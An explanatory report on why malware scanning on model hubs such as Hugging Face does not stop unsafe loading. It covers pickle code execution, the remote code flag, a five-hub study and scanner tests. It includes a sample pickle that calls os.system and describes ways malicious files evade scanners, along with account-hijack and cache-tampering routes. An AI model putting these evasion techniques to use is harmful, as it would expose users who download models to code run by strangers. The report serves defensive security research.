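# Why Malware Scanning on Model Hubs Does Not Stop Developers from Loading Models Unsafely

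## How loading a shared model can run someone else's code

A model hub is a website and programming interface where people publish and download trained machine-learning models. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often start from one that someone else has trained. The largest hub is Hugging Face, owned by a company of the same name. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 entries in late October 2026. The publisher is the person or organisation that uploads a model, and the user is the developer who downloads it and loads it in a program.

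Depending on the file format and a few settings, loading a shared model can run code that its publisher wrote. That code runs on the user's own machine, with access to whatever the user's programs can reach. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and labels the files it has scanned, and its loading library requires users to opt in before some kinds of code run. Developers still publish and load models in ways that let a stranger's code run. Whether a scanner catches malware is a separate question from whether it changes what developers do.

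Hugging Face receives too many uploads to check by hand. It gained about 2 million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026, or some 6,500 a day, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn figures. But 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to the Hugging Face figures in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

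### What happens during loading

A model repository is a folder with a version history. It holds the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and a configuration file, which records settings such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. Some repositories also hold Python files.

Most users never handle these files one by one. They write a single line, such as this one from Hugging Face's *Loading models* guide to transformers, the company's Python library:

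```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf")
```

The library downloads the configuration and weights to a cache folder on the user's disk, so later loads can skip the download. It reads the configuration to find the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and the calculations inside them. It picks its own Python class for that architecture and builds a model filled with random numbers. Then it opens the weights file, replaces the random numbers with the trained ones, and moves the model to the processor that will run it.

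Normally, all the code in this sequence comes from the library, and the repository supplies only data. This is not true if the weights are in pickle format or if the repository includes its own code for building the model.

### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a small program that an interpreter inside Python runs one instruction at a time to rebuild the saved object. According to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), the instructions put values on a stack and combine them, and the user gets back whatever is on top at the end. Many instructions only create simple values such as numbers and lists, but others import a function by name or call an imported function.

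Python's *pickle* documentation contains a complete pickle that does nothing except print a line:

```
cos
system
(S'echo hello world'
tR.
```

The letter `c` imports the function that the next two names identify, here `system` from the module `os`, which runs text as an operating system command. The bracket marks where the function's arguments begin. `S` puts the text "echo hello world" on the stack, `t` collects everything after the bracket into a list of arguments, and `R` calls the function with them. The full stop ends the program. Loading this file with Python's standard loader prints "hello world" and returns 0, the operating system's code for success. If the text were a command to delete a folder or send a password file to another computer, Python would run that instead.

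The feature exists because some objects are awkward to store directly. A programmer can give such an object's class a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. Pickle writes the function's name and arguments into the file when it saves the object, and calls the function when somebody opens the file. A machine-learning library might use this to record an instruction to read the weights from a particular file. Pickle doesn't store the function's code, so the function must already exist on the user's machine. But an attacker can use functions that come with Python, such as `os.system` or `eval`, which runs any Python expression it receives as text. The attacker can also place the harmful call before the normal instructions, so that the user still gets a working model.

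Many people open pickle files without knowing it. PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, saves models with pickle by default. Its usual output, a file ending in `.pt` or `.pth`, is a ZIP archive containing a folder of raw numbers and a pickle named `data.pkl`, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. Python's developers tell users never to open a pickle from an untrusted source, and Kellas and colleagues date public warnings about the format to 2011. Researchers have since found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or open a reverse shell, which lets an outsider type commands on the victim's computer.

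### Custom code

A loading library can build only the architectures it has code for. Older neural networks combined standard layers, so a configuration file was enough to describe them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is no longer true of many current language models, because their designers invent new components, such as a new way of encoding each word's position, and the weights are useless without the code that applies them.

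The repository for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, includes a Python file, `configuration_deepseek.py`, which defines a class for the architecture's settings. To load the model with the repository's own code, the user adds `trust_remote_code=True` to the loading call, and the transformers library downloads the Python and runs it. Without such a mechanism, every user of a new architecture would have to rebuild it by hand or wait for the library's maintainers to add it.

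Publishing a model this way takes little work. In the example in Hugging Face's *Customizing models* guide, the publisher writes one Python file for the settings and another for the layers. A registration command adds an entry named `auto_map` to the configuration file, which the library uses to find each class in the right file. Another command uploads the weights, configuration and code together.

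The `trust_remote_code` setting is off by default. When a user turns it on, the library automatically imports files with certain names, such as those beginning with `modeling_`, and their code runs with the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts. The setting cannot restrict what that code does. PyTorch Hub, a loading service built into PyTorch, has a similar setting called `trust_repo`. Its models are stored in GitHub repositories, and each has a script, `hubconf.py`, that fetches and builds the model, so loading a model normally involves running the repository's code.

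Custom code is easier for a careful user to check than a pickle, because it is plain text that a programmer can read on the hub before running it. A pickle is usually binary, and although Python's `pickletools` module can list its instructions without running them, most people who load models have no other reason to learn how to read that list.

### Two safer ways to load weights

Safetensors is a file format that Hugging Face designed to replace pickle for storing weights. A file begins with eight bytes that give the length of the header. The header is structured text that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of numbers. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The format has no instructions for importing or calling a function, so a program that reads the file has nothing to execute. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the format also limits the header to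 100 megabytes and forbids gaps between the blocks, which prevents someone from building a file that is valid in two formats at once.

Hugging Face and two partners commissioned an outside security audit of safetensors. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, but that missing checks had allowed double-format files. The developers have since fixed this. Transformers now chooses the safetensors version of the weights whenever a repository has one, but nearly half of the popular repositories on Hugging Face still contained pickle files in March 2025.

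Safetensors is less flexible than pickle. Pickle can save almost any Python object, including one that needs special functions to restore it. Safetensors saves only labeled blocks of numbers and a few lines of descriptive text, so publishers must store anything else in their model files separately.

Weights-only loading leaves the file unchanged and restricts the program that opens it. PyTorch replaces the standard pickle interpreter with one that has an allowlist, a short list of the only functions it may use. These are the functions needed to rebuild blocks of numbers and a few basic types, and the interpreter cannot import anything new. Python's documentation shows the same approach in a loader that accepts only five harmless types. When that loader receives the "hello world" file above, it stops with an error because `os.system` is not on its list.

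PyTorch has used weights-only loading by default since version 2.6. Its developers warn that a malicious file can still crash the program or exhaust the machine's resources, and they try to prevent memory corruption but do not promise to. Weights-only loading also rejects harmless files that use a function outside the allowlist. The user then sees an error message explaining how to add the function to the allowlist or set `weights_only=False` to load the file without restriction, with advice to do either only if they trust the source.

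Safetensors and weights-only loading give the user a model's weights but not the code that builds the model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) separates formats that can restore a whole model in one call from formats that hold only part of it. With weights alone, the user has to get the model's definition from an installed library, a download or a copied script. If the library doesn't already include the architecture, the definition is likely to be custom code from the same stranger who published the weights. A repository can therefore store all its weights in safetensors and still need the remote code flag.

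### Unsafe practices and who chooses them

"Unsafe" describes a way of publishing or loading a model, not the model itself. Most models that people load unsafely do no harm. The practice is unsafe because the user's security then depends on the publisher being honest and on nobody having broken into the publisher's account.

| Practice | Who chooses it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights only as pickle | Publisher | Users have no safer file to pick |
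| Opening a pickle file without restriction | User, or the maintainer of a library that does it for the user | Any function the file names can run |
| Switching on the remote code flag without reading the code | User, after the publisher has made custom code necessary | The repository's Python runs with the user's privileges |
| Loading a revision that is not pinned | User, usually by leaving the default alone | The code can change between one load and the next |
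| Ignoring a label | User | A file that a scanner has flagged still gets loaded |

A library's maintainers can also turn off safe loading for their users. Kellas and colleagues describe this happening in flair, a text-analysis library. One of its models, which finds names in English sentences, has been downloaded more than a million times. Flair's models use functions that are not on PyTorch's allowlist, so the maintainers disabled weights-only loading inside flair's loading function. Anyone who calls that function loads a pickle without restrictions, without having chosen to. Hugging Face's scanner does flag the file's imports as suspicious, but to establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to go through the pickle's operations by hand and then read flair's source code. Someone who just wants to find names in a text can't reasonably be expected to do that.

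By default, transformers fetches the revision named `main`, which is normally the newest version of the repository, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. A user can instead pin the model to a commit hash, which identifies one exact version. Hugging Face's loading guide recommends this for custom code, since a user who read the Python files in March and loads `main` in June may run files that nobody on the team has read. The same guide tells users to take care with custom models even though the hub scans every repository for malware.

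Users, hubs and publishers each have some reason to think that another is handling the problem. Siddiq and colleagues point out that users rely on the hub's reputation and default settings, hubs rely on publishers to upload responsibly, and publishers rely on the hub to check and isolate what they upload. Careless publishers also add to the risk, for instance by leaving a password in a script or writing code that an attacker can later exploit.

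### How an attacker reaches the user

Siddiq and colleagues set out three scenarios. They have custom code in mind, but a pickle file would serve an attacker about as well.

An attacker can download a harmless model, add a few malicious lines to its Python files, and upload the result from his own account as an improved or compatible version. Anyone who wants to use the copy has to turn on the remote code flag, and the added lines then run with the rest of the code. Pinning the version doesn't help, because the copy was malicious from the start. Reading the code or getting the model from its original publisher might help.

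A hijacked account is harder to guard against. The attacker steals a trusted publisher's password or access token and changes the real repository. The publisher's reputation, verified badge and download count then help the attacker, because people switch the flag on more readily for a source they know. Downloads are so concentrated that hijacking one popular account could reach more users than thousands of malicious copies. Users who follow `main` get the attacker's version the next time the library checks for updates, but those who pinned an earlier revision keep getting the old code.

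Attackers can also tamper with files after they leave the repository. An attacker who controls a mirror or proxy server, which many companies use for downloads, can alter the code before it reaches the user. An attacker with write access to the cache can replace the files stored there. A scan of the repository on the hub would find nothing wrong, because the original files are unchanged. The altered copy can then run every time the model is loaded, without contacting the hub.

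## What a comparison of five model hubs shows

The claim that scanning does not change what developers do comes from a comparison of five model hubs that Siddiq and colleagues published in January 2026. Of the five, only Hugging Face scans uploads extensively for malware, yet the code in its repositories is not consistently cleaner than the code on hubs with no known scanning. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that technical defences alone are not enough to change developers' behaviour. Their figures are useful for showing how much custom code the hubs hold, but are weak evidence about the effect of scanning.

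### Finding the code that runs during loading

Siddiq and colleagues started with 15 popular hubs and kept the five that are open to the public, let a researcher retrieve information on every repository, and can run custom code through a standard loading call. These are Hugging Face, PyTorch Hub, the Chinese hubs ModelScope and OpenCSG, and OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models with its own loading library.

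They counted a repository as having custom code if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a Python file with a name that loading libraries look for, such as `hubconf.py` or anything beginning with `modeling_`. For OpenMMLab, they counted every repository. The file name rule probably includes too many repositories, because it also accepts any with a file called `__init__.py`, which Python programmers routinely put in folders of code.

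By this count, 1.74% of Hugging Face's model repositories have custom code (36,697 of 2,107,935). The share is 3.20% on OpenCSG (6,165 of 192,556) and 4.65% on ModelScope (3,193 of 68,736). All 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub and all 16 on OpenMMLab have custom code, which brings the total to about 46,000. On Hugging Face, publishers created fewer than a hundred such repositories a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025.

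Much of the Python in a repository never runs when someone loads the model. It may be a utility script or an old version that nobody deleted. To exclude such files, Siddiq and colleagues used JARVIS, a program that maps the functions in code and the calls between them. They started from the files that a loading library opens first, followed every call and import, and dropped the files they could not reach. This cut 128,487 Python files to 67,009. This kind of map can miss functions that a program chooses by name while it runs, so the researchers treat their results as a lower bound.

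They then ran four code analysers:

- Bandit checks Python code for constructs that are often risky, mostly one statement at a time.
- Semgrep matches code against a shared collection of patterns.
- CodeQL turns a program into a database and can follow data from one function to another.
- YARA searches for telltale text and byte sequences, and malware researchers use it widely. Siddiq and colleagues gave it 7,657 rules.

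A repository counted as flagged if an analyser reported at least one finding in it.

### What each hub does to protect users

Siddiq and colleagues also went through each hub's documentation and, where they could, its source code. This is what they found as of October 2025:

| Hub | Who can publish | Malware scanning | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone; badges confirm an organisation's identity | Several scanners, on every upload | Banners about the remote code flag; labels beside files |
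| ModelScope | Anyone | None documented | A warning about the remote code flag, after download |
| OpenCSG | Anyone, with optional moderation | None documented | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | Anyone | None documented | A prompt before loading, through `trust_repo` |
| OpenMMLab | Contributors whose code a maintainer has reviewed | None documented | None documented |

A hub listed as "None documented" may still scan files without disclosing it. No hub ran custom code in a full sandbox, a closed-off environment that would limit the damage. Even Hugging Face's warnings are incomplete, because the sample code on its model pages has no warning about the remote code flag.

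### Flagged repositories on each hub

If scanning made publishers more careful, Hugging Face should have the lowest or nearly the lowest rates. The percentages below are shares of the repositories with custom code, not of all models.

| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
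| ModelScope | 3,193 | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 46.15% | 38.46% | none | 11.53% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 75.00% | 12.50% | none | 75.00% |

Hugging Face does far better than OpenCSG on Bandit, about the same on Semgrep and much worse on CodeQL. ModelScope has the lowest Bandit rate of the five and more than three times Hugging Face's Semgrep rate. OpenMMLab is the only hub where a person reviews every contribution, and Bandit flagged three quarters of its repositories (only 12 of 16).

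Siddiq and colleagues base their conclusion on the unsafe code that remains on Hugging Face. Although it has the most advanced scanning and warnings of the five hubs, its publishers still upload code that opens pickle files, runs text as code and downloads models without pinning a version. Publishers have also been slow to adopt safetensors, and Siddiq and colleagues suggest that convenience and habit outweigh security.

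### What the analysers flagged

A flagged repository may be harmless. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings (74,298) were `assert` statements, which Bandit rates as low severity. The shares on OpenCSG and ModelScope were similar. An `assert` stops the program if a condition is false. Python removes these statements when it compiles optimised code, so a programmer who relies on one for protection may lose that protection. The example in Bandit's *B101* documentation is a check that a user has logged in before the program displays some assets. Code that builds a model more often uses `assert` to check that two blocks of numbers have matching sizes, and removing that check usually means only that the user doesn't get a clear error message.

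Siddiq and colleagues write in their discussion that such low-severity flaws appear in 60 to 80% of affected repositories. Their table gives roughly that range as a share of findings. The share of repositories can differ, because a flagged repository on Hugging Face has 34 Bandit findings on average.

Possible hard-coded passwords make up another 11% of the Bandit findings on Hugging Face. Many of these are probably false positives. The source code of Bandit's *general hardcoded password* module treats a variable as a likely password if its name ends in `_token`. Language models use a tokenizer to split text into units called tokens, and the tokenizer's settings have names like `pad_token`. If a publisher's code gives that setting an ordinary text value, Bandit reports a possible password. According to the documentation for Bandit's *B105* rule, the rule can be noisy.

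Passwords are also the only category where Hugging Face's scanning might have visibly affected these numbers, because one of its scanners, TruffleHog, looks for leaked credentials. Possible passwords make up about the same share of Bandit's findings on ModelScope, which has no documented scanning, as on Hugging Face. But Bandit's possible passwords include tokenizer settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about real passwords.

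Most of Semgrep's findings with a weakness code concern unsafe pickle loading, which makes its results look more serious. But its most frequent finding on all three large hubs is one the study lists as "numpy in pytorch". The security company Trail of Bits publishes two Semgrep rules with similar names. The first, *numpy-in-pytorch-modules*, is a performance rule against mixing two numerical libraries, which is inefficient and can cause trouble when converting the model to another format. The second, *numpy-in-pytorch-datasets*, is a security rule about random numbers and carries a weakness code.

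The performance rule, "numpy in pytorch", is almost certainly the one without a weakness code. The study's percentages imply 756 Semgrep findings on ModelScope, of which 429 have a code. The difference, 327, is exactly the number of "numpy in pytorch" findings. The 429 findings with a code can account for at most 429 of the 509 flagged repositories, so Semgrep must have flagged at least 80 repositories only for inefficient code.

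CodeQL has the same problem in a more extreme form, with a single rule producing 98% of its alerts on Hugging Face. That rule looks for comparisons whose timing could reveal a secret to an attacker, but model-building code rarely compares secrets. YARA is the only one of the four tools that searches for malware, and 83% of its matches on Hugging Face were for the signature of a 3D graphics file format. Siddiq and colleagues do not regard YARA's matches as clear evidence of malicious code.

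Some findings do describe real risks. Semgrep found 1,557 cases of PyTorch code using pickle on Hugging Face, and 494 uses of `eval`. However, a careless `eval` is mainly a danger when the publisher is honest and someone else finds a way to pass it their own text. A malicious publisher doesn't need it, because the user has already allowed all of the repository's code to run.

Ordinary Python packages provide a rough baseline. In *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI*, Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Rindell (2021) ran Bandit on 197,726 packages from Python's public registry. Bandit flagged about 46% of them, even with the `assert` rule switched off because it had been prone to false positives in early tests. Hugging Face's rate is much lower, at 7.70% with `assert` included. The difference is not good evidence that the scanners work, because a package is often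 a complete program, while the load-time code in the hub study averages about one and a half files per repository. Size may not explain the whole gap either, since Ruohonen and colleagues found that it predicted the number of findings poorly.

### Why the comparison says little about scanning

The analysers examined what publishers had uploaded, so they could not measure how many users loaded a flagged model, read its code first or paid attention to a label. Siddiq and colleagues also studied about 600 online developer discussions of the remote code flag, but those posts don't show how often people load models unsafely. The rates also give every repository equal weight, although a small fraction of repositories accounts for nearly all downloads.

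A partial exception is Bandit's most frequent medium-severity finding on Hugging Face, with 3,803 cases, which is code that downloads something from the hub without pinning an exact version. In these cases the publisher is also a user and is loading another repository's files unsafely. Bandit's rule, *B615*, treats even a named release such as "v1.0.0" as unsafe, because an attacker could attach that name to different files. The finding is therefore some evidence of loading habits on a hub that scans. But pinning is a choice about how to download a file, so a malware scanner would not be expected to flag its absence.

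The same is true of nearly everything the analysers flagged. A malware scanner looks for code written to do harm. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the security company JFrog, JFrog's scanner checks any code it detects in a model file for malicious use, since such code is not always malicious. When Siddiq and colleagues ran several malware scanners on the repositories, the scanners found nothing in the custom code that runs during loading. The malware scan therefore doesn't warn a publisher about a careless `eval` in a Python file, so a publisher who leaves it there isn't ignoring a warning from the scan. This problem would remain even if all the analysers' findings were accurate.

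The hubs also differ in ways unrelated to scanning. OpenCSG's Bandit rate of 31.92% is the highest of the three large hubs, but much of its code probably came from elsewhere. In 2024 OpenCSG added a feature for copying repositories in bulk from other sites, and that August it gained 3,863 repositories with custom code, more than 60% of its total in the study. The people who wrote the copied code published it on another site, under whatever safeguards that site had. If many of the copies came from Hugging Face, the study is partly comparing Hugging Face's code with copies of the same code.

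People also copy code within a hub. When a well-known model comes out, others upload thousands of fine-tuned or compressed versions, often with its code. One careless line by the original author can appear in all of them, so the 36,697 repositories reflect far fewer separate decisions about how to write code.

Finally, the study has no measurements from before Hugging Face began scanning. The hub's publishers may have been more careless then, or the hub may have introduced scanning because it attracted more attackers than the others. Data from a single point in time cannot separate these possibilities. Research on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, shows how a simple comparison can mislead. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) compared projects' scores for security practices with how quickly they updated vulnerable components. In a regression, projects with higher scores updated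 faster. When the researchers matched projects with similar characteristics, the higher-scoring ones updated more slowly on average, although larger and newer projects still seemed to benefit.

The data indicate that unsafe code persists on a hub with heavy scanning, but they cannot show whether there would be more of it without the scanning.

### A study that could show an effect

A hub could test whether notifying publishers of scanner findings leads them to replace the flagged files. It would pick a problem that its scanner detects, such as a pickle file with a suspicious import, and notify a random half of the affected publishers. After a few months, it would count how many in each half had replaced the file.

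*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) already tested security notices this way. The researchers sent notices to the operators of vulnerable internet systems, but none to a control group of 304. The remediation rate was 45.3% when the notice described a possible attack and 52.0% when it did not. In the control group it was 4.3%, which indicates how much remediation would have happened without a notice.

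The control group has to stay uninformed until the experiment ends. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) explains that companies that learn of a problem may contact business partners in the control group. On a model hub, a fix could instead spread through copied code, so an experimenter would do better to assign each original model and its fine-tuned and compressed versions to the same group.

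*Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the effect of a scan report from the effect of having a reason to act on it. The study followed 84 software engineering students in 14 teams, each building a multiplayer Android game. Every team received security scan reports. Eight teams could earn bonus marks for improving their security results. Halving the number of issues per line between two assessments, for example, earned five marks out of ten. The other six teams could earn the same maximum bonus for general code quality. Teams with the security bonus had a median of 5 security issues per 100 lines, compared with 8 in the other teams, a statistically significant difference.

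Both groups had the same information, so the reward probably caused the difference, although some of it could come from the teaching because Rass and colleagues assigned whole course sections to each condition. The result is consistent with the idea that a scan report has more effect when something depends on it. Every team received reports, so the effect of the reports alone cannot be measured. An experiment on a model hub would need a third group of publishers who receive no report to measure that effect.

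Testing how a label affects users would require a separate experiment, in which the hub shows the label to some visitors and hides it from others. The hub's download records could then provide a rough measure of behaviour. When a user loads a model with the remote code flag on, transformers fetches the repository's Python files as well as its weights, and the hub can record that request. The records would not include later loads from the user's cache or show whether anyone had read the code.

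## What hub scanners check and what they miss

Hugging Face scans a repository each time its publisher pushes a commit, which is a saved set of changes. Every file goes through a malware scanner, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, and the result can take a few minutes to appear. A file has no badge while the result is pending or if the scan fails, so a user who sees no badge can't tell which is the case.

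### From upload to label

Hugging Face's documentation describes five scanners:

| Scanner | What it reads | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Every file | Signatures, or telltale patterns, of known malware |
| PickleScan | Pickle files | Imports of dangerous functions |
| TruffleHog | Every repository | Passwords, access tokens and keys left in by mistake |
| Guardian, from the company Protect AI | Files in public repositories | Known types of exploit in pickle, Keras and other formats |
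| JFrog's scanner | Model files | Malicious use of code inside the file |

PickleScan reads a pickle's instructions without running them and lists the functions and classes that the file imports. The hub shows this list beside the file and highlights any import that looks suspicious. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* cautions that the company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and does not audit Python packages, and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

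The same guide warns that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. This warning is probably out of date, because Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has announced an update that detects such risks in common model files, including `.pt` and `.pkl`.

TruffleHog mainly protects the publisher. When it finds a credential that still works, Hugging Face emails the repository's owner, according to its *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024). For a malicious file, the same overview mentions only a notice on the repository, so a publisher who doesn't revisit the page may never learn of the finding.

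Protect AI pays outside researchers for reports of new flaws in model formats and turns the reports into checks. Its *4M Models Scanned* counts more than 200 reports in the programme's first months.

Hugging Face's scanning pipeline may also include VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many antivirus programs. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its verdicts now appear beside files on Hugging Face, but the menu of Hugging Face's security documentation lists only Protect AI and JFrog as outside scanners.

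Digregorio and colleagues found that the hub labels each file with the most severe verdict from any scanner, so one alarm is enough to mark a file "unsafe", whatever the other scanners report.

### Flagged files stay online

According to its documentation, Hugging Face shows visitors a warning if a scanner finds any file in a repository unsafe. It advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository appears safe again. The scanning guides don't mention blocking downloads, and they give no rule for when the company disables a repository.

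Download figures suggest that the label doesn't stop people from using a repository. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 repositories that publishers had created between July 2025 and June 2026 and that each had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Twenty-one pickle files in them had the label "unsafe", and the most popular of these files belonged to a repository with about 600,000 downloads a month. (Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files and judged them harmless.)

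Anyone who doesn't visit the hub's website can also easily miss the warnings. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes them as a little tag next to the file, meant for people browsing the hub. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a user who downloads models from the command line asked how to see the scan results before downloading. The reply pointed to an option in the hub's API that is off by default.

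### An upload test

Digregorio and colleagues tested the pipeline with files whose contents they knew. They had found six flaws in model-loading software, each of which let a model file run any code an attacker chose. Three were in Keras, a framework for building neural networks, and three were in Skops, a format for models made with scikit-learn, a library for more traditional machine learning. Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022, and the format's developers promote it as a secure alternative to pickle.

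With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded one working exploit for each flaw. They did not disguise the files, and they waited until several weeks after the flaws became public. For comparison, they uploaded five more Keras models. Some had a Lambda layer, which can hold arbitrary Python code, and one of those layers was malicious.

PickleScan returned "not a pickle" for all eleven files, and ClamAV returned "no issue" for all eleven. The other verdicts differed:

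| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Label on the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit A, newer format | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras exploit B, newer format | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras exploit C, older format | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops exploit A | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
| Skops exploit B | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
| Malicious pickle opened through Skops | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
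| Malicious Lambda layer, newer format | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, older format | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, newer format | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, older format | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| No Lambda layer, newer format | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Of the seven malicious files, four received the label "unsafe", two received "safe", and one never received a label, even after a second upload.

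The two Skops exploits passed because none of the scanners supported the format. Protect AI had no checks for Skops but still returned "no issue", and JFrog returned "not a model". Because no scanner returned a warning, the hub labelled the files "safe". A label such as "not checked" would have been accurate, and Digregorio and colleagues recommend something similar. The Skops developers have since fixed the flaws, so the two files should no longer work against an up-to-date installation. But JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine formats that the company's Xray product can check, and Skops is not among them.

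The test also shows why a hub would want several scanners. Only Protect AI caught Keras exploit A, and only JFrog caught the malicious Lambda layer in the newer format. Protect AI's detection of exploit A was to be expected, since Hugging Face had already announced new Protect AI checks and cited the flaw it exploits as an example of what they could detect.

PickleScan missed the malicious pickle apparently because the file's name determined whether it inspected the contents. When the researchers uploaded the same file under different names, the scanner recognised it as a pickle with some file extensions but not with others.

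### Custom code beside the model

The upload test used only model files. Python files in the same repository get much less scrutiny, although they run when a user turns on the remote code flag. ClamAV scans them, but it compares them with known malware, and a few newly written lines of Python are unlikely to match anything.

Siddiq and colleagues scanned load-time code with four open-source tools, ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, and found nothing. These tools mainly look for harmful code packed inside model files. We can't tell from this result whether the load-time code contained no malware or the tools were unable to recognise it.

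A tool that examines what code does might suit these files better. VirusTotal is developing one called Code Insight, which uses language models to explain how code behaves.

### Functions that are not on the list

PickleScan and ModelScan rely heavily on denylists, which cover only the functions that their maintainers have thought of. Python and the packages that developers install with it contain many functions that can start a program or open a network connection, some of them in unexpected places.

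*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) tested scanners on 15 malicious files that tried to do the same harm through different functions. ModelScan caught 7 of them, PickleScan 11, ModelAudit 14, and Trail of Bits' Fickling all 15. Fickling flags anything not on its allowlist, and Qin and colleagues found that this included nearly every harmless model it could read.

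Hugging Face's pickle guide also proposes an allowlist, with a warning for any file that imports something not on it. Lengthening the denylist is less promising, because the same function can rebuild part of a harmless model in one file and carry out an attack in another, and a scanner that checks only the function's name can't distinguish the two uses.

Qin and colleagues built two malicious pickles in which the instruction that fetches the harmful function doesn't contain the function's name. ModelScan read both files to the end and reported nothing. PickleScan flagged both, but only because they contained another import that it did not recognise.

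### Files that the scanner and the library open differently

A scanner has to unpack PyTorch's archives, and other libraries' compressed files, before it can read the pickle instructions inside. Its developers write their unpacking code separately from the loading library's maintainers. If the library can open a file that the scanner can't, the scanner can't read the pickle inside, but the pickle still runs on the user's machine.

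This happened in a case that the security company ReversingLabs made public in February 2025 under the name nullifAI. It had found two malicious PyTorch models on Hugging Face that PickleScan had missed, probably because they used a different compression format, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. PickleScan also had trouble with broken pickles because it checked that a file was valid before scanning it. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so any harmful instructions before the damaged part run before Python detects the damage. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face quickly removed them.

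Scanners still miss malicious files that loading libraries accept. Ali and Case delivered a malicious pickle in ten ways that a loading library would accept. ModelAudit caught five, PickleScan and Fickling three each, and ModelScan two. Qin and colleagues tried seven files from earlier research on the same weakness, and ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling failed to scan any of them.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, uses the framework's own code to unpack the file and takes over just before the pickle's instructions would run. It then works through the instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and a language model judges whether those serve to rebuild the model in the file. In three runs on the researchers' own benchmark, DITTO detected all 92 malicious files. An independent test would be more convincing, but the approach removes the need to maintain separate unpacking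 code that matches the framework's.

### Scans that end without a verdict

Accuracy figures can hide the files that a scanner never finished checking. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) built 170 artificial pickle and PyTorch files and scanned them offline with ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling. They grouped variants of the same file, which left 70 malicious groups, 65 harmless groups and 10 groups of damaged files with no correct classification.

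ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict, but it reached one for only 67 of the 135 groups with a correct answer. It caught 22 malicious groups and left the other 48 unfinished. The usual measure of detection is recall, the number of malicious items caught divided by the number caught plus the number wrongly passed. Lan and colleagues calculate it only from finished scans:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{22}{22 + 0} = 100\%$$

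If the unfinished scans count as misses, the figure is 22 out of 70, or 31%. The number that matters to a user depends on what the hub displays when a scan fails. Leaving off the badge is at least accurate, while displaying "no issue" would be misleading.

ModelAudit and Fickling each flagged all 48 malicious groups that ModelScan did not finish scanning. This supports Hugging Face's use of several scanners, although ModelAudit also flagged most of the harmless groups. The 31% is not an estimate for the hub, because the files were artificial and the test did not include Guardian. Protect AI publishes both Guardian and ModelScan, but Hugging Face uses Guardian.

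Files without a verdict are fairly common on the hub. Of the 9,544 pickle files Qin and colleagues found in the popular repositories they examined, 685 (about 7%) had no valid scan result from Hugging Face. One was in a repository with 2.6 million downloads a month. The researchers inspected the 685 files by hand and found no malicious behaviour.

### Malicious models that Hugging Face had not flagged

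The scanners described so far try to work out what a file would do without running it. Ali and Case's ModelShield instead loads the model, runs it on made-up input and records its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to another computer. ModelShield traces each request back to the model operation that caused it, so that the framework's ordinary activity doesn't set off an alarm. It then compares the sequence of requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. For example, reading a private key and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address would match a pattern for theft.

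ModelShield scanned 145,000 models that people had uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. At the time, Hugging Face had flagged six of the 41 and some of the files in a seventh, but none of the other 34.

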